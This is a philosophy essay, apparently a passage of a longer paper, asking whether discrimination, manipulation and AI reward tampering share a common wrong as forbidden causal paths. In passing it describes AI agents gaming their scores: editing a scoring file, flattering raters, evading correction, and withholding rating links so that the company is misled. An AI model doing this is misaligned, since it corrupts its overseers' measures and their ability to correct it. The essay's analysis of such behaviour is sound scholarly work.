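Massimo Renzo defends a version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act for reasons and makes it serve the manipulator's ends. A recommender system that hardens a user's opinions to get more clicks fits this description well. Farquhar and colleagues use similar language, though they apply it to parts of the world rather than to people.

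Kant's ban on using people merely as means doesn't explain what is wrong with ordinary discrimination. A manager who fires a woman because he dislikes women isn't using her for anything, since he only wants to be rid of her. A restaurant owner who won't hire members of a certain race because his customers are racist isn't using the applicants either, since he treats them as obstacles to profit. Kant's principle also requires people to treat each other as ends, and both the manager and the owner violate that requirement. But a burglar violates it too, so it is too broad to explain what is special about influence along a forbidden path.

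The moral objection to using people applies to reward tampering only when the scoring process includes people, as when an agent flatters its human raters. It doesn't apply to an agent that edits a file, because that agent is using a program, and programs exist to be used.

Affirmative action shows another weakness in this idea. Suppose a college admits more students from a disadvantaged group partly so that all its students will learn in a diverse class. If the college uses anyone as a means, it uses the students it admits, though not merely as a means, since they get a place they wanted. The rejected applicants are the most likely to complain, but the college doesn't use them at all.

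### Acting on a consideration that ought to be excluded

Race is relevant to the restaurant owner's profits, but it still seems wrong for him to take it into account. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The owner has an exclusionary reason to ignore his customers' racism.

This idea is closest to the mathematics, since correcting each of the three wrongs means leaving something out of the calculation. For discrimination, this is some of the effects of an applicant's race. For manipulation, it is the clicks a recommender could gain by changing opinions, and for reward tampering, it is the points a robot could gain by editing its program.

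But people exclude considerations for many reasons. A referee should ignore which team comes from his home town, and an examiner should ignore a candidate's handwriting. Calling race, opinions and the scoring program excluded considerations mostly repeats that the paths through them are forbidden, without explaining why.

The reason for excluding race matters a great deal to whether a college's affirmative action policy is wrong, even though the causal path from race to the decision is the same whichever reason applies. If selectors should never consider race, the policy is as wrong as any other use of race. If they should ignore race because considering it tends to demean or harm a group that is already badly off, a policy that favours such a group is much easier to defend. Hellman's and Lippert-Rasmussen's theories seem to support this second view. Eidelson's would probably require a closer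 look at whether the committee gives the rejected applicants' interests equal weight.

The cases also differ in whose reasoning should exclude the bad consideration. The restaurant owner lets one into his own reasoning, while Hansel tries to put one into Gretel's by making his preference count for more with her than it should. A considerate friend might also think about how easily sulking works on Gretel, in order to avoid upsetting her, so Hansel's mistake is probably not that he considers this.

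Some wrongs consist in failing to consider something. The employer with the height rule never thought about sex, and Moreau objects that he should have thought about how the rule affects women. The philosopher Michael Klenk similarly describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences another person without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to them. Ignoring more considerations would not by itself improve either the employer's or the manipulator's conduct.

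### Usurping someone's authority to decide

Susser and colleagues write that manipulation "presumes to decide for us how and why we ought to live". On this view, people have authority over some decisions, and manipulation is wrong because the manipulator makes those decisions for them.

Manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. Susser and colleagues quote Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. They also imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. They accept that such manipulation could still be justified when it is the only way to save a life. Noggle also accepts that manipulating someone for their own good may be justified if nothing else will work.

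The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner she has decided to leave but is tempted to go back to. Most people would probably forgive the friend but think that honest help would have been better. On Renzo's account, this is because the friend still imposes an end on her, even though that end is her own wellbeing. But the friend is also defending a decision she made herself. To say whose authority he usurps, we'd have to choose between the woman who decided to leave and the woman who wants to return. The designers that Carroll and colleagues describe face the same choice between Bob's preferences at different times.

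The idea applies well to much reward tampering. The designers have the authority to say what counts as success, and an agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction takes that decision away from them. The idea also applies to some discrimination. A law that bans women from dangerous jobs for their own protection takes away a decision that should be theirs, much as a well-meaning manipulator does. This objection to paternalism is the most convincing of the possible overlaps between discrimination and manipulation.

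Most discrimination isn't paternalistic, however. The owner of a small firm has the authority to decide whom to hire. When he rejects a woman because of her sex, he misuses that authority, but he doesn't take over a decision that belongs to her. Moreau's idea of deliberative freedom comes closest to connecting discrimination with paternalism, since a woman who expects such rejections may plan her career around them. But she still makes that decision herself, even though he has made it harder.

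The designers' authority also differs in kind from Scanlon's over his apartment or the woman's over her relationship. The designers have theirs because they built or own the robot, and they can sell that authority along with the robot. If they built the robot to pick pockets, it is doubtful that their authority would give anyone a moral reason to respect its reward function.

### Who wrongs whom

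Discrimination most obviously wrongs the person whom the employer fires or rejects. Philosophers disagree about whether it also wrongs everyone else in the same group, and the answer depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong. A message that demeans women also demeans those who never applied for the job, whereas failing to give one applicant's interests equal weight seems to wrong mainly her. Manipulation wrongs its target and sometimes others, as when Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello into killing Desdemona. When reward tampering wrongs anyone, it often wrongs the designers or owners who relied on the score. For example, the customer service agents that withheld the rating link from belligerent customers misled the company about the quality of its service.

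Philosophers usually think of discrimination as comparative, because a manager who discriminates against women treats them worse than men. If he has only female employees, we have to compare how he treats an employee with how he would have treated her if she had been a man, which is the comparison that counterfactual fairness makes. Manipulation and tampering also involve counterfactual comparisons, since any claim about an effect does, but whether they are wrong doesn't depend on how anyone else is treated. A manager who starts firing men and women at random has stopped discriminating, even if random firing is wrong for other reasons. But a company that hardens some users' opinions can't excuse itself by pointing out that it hardens everyone's.

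It is harder to say who the wrongdoer is when an AI system makes the decision. A regression model that scores job applicants doesn't deliberate, so it can't fail to respect anyone in Eidelson's sense. On Hellman's theory this wouldn't matter, because the employer could still demean the applicants by using the model. The employer also has the power that Hellman considers necessary to demean someone.

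Some philosophers deny that manipulation requires intention, so an algorithm can manipulate, while others say that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense. Klenk's definition fits an algorithm that selects whatever keeps people on a website, without regard to whether it gives them good reasons to stay. One could also trace the wrong to designers who didn't take enough care. A definition of manipulation needn't settle who is responsible, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says that designers remain responsible for safety even when their systems behave in ways they couldn't predict.

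A social media company might reply that its feed has to influence people somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car. The passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. The comparison fits a company that chooses a polarising feed because it is profitable. It fits less well if every available feed would change people's opinions and the company has honestly tried to choose a harmless one.

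A company that builds a discriminatory hiring system or a manipulative feed is plausibly a wrongdoer, and its applicants or users are the victims. In reward tampering, where a robot edits its own score, the company that built the robot is usually the victim. If the robot isn't a moral agent, the tampering has no wrongdoer, just as a fault in the company's accounting software would have none. The company may still wrong other people by negligently releasing a robot that might tamper, but this is an ordinary failure of care, and negligently releasing a robot with faulty brakes would be just as wrong.

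### What a shared form is good for

Defenders of the comparison can concede all of this and still say that the shared form matters, as it does with consent. A patient's consent to surgery, a homeowner's invitation to a guest and a boxer's agreement to a fight all make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. Requiring consent protects different things in these cases, including health, property and physical safety. But people who think about one kind of consent can learn from those who think about another, because both face the same questions about how much someone must know to consent and whether they can change their mind.

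The forbidden paths in discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering may be similar. In each case, two actions can have the same result, but one is acceptable and the other isn't because the influence took a different route. Checking only the results misses this difference. Methods for blocking these paths can also transfer from one case to another without a common moral reason for forbidding them. MONA kept nationality out of the loan decisions, and it would have done so regardless of why discrimination is wrong.

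This is the best case for unity, and a good one, but the moral reason for forbidding a path still determines whether a borrowed method has solved the problem. Noggle holds that manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, so a path-specific objective would largely satisfy him even though it still allows accidental influence. A hiring system built on the same principle might also satisfy Eidelson if it gave no weight to an applicant's sex. But it could still adopt the height rule, and anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it harms women would say the system was still discriminating.
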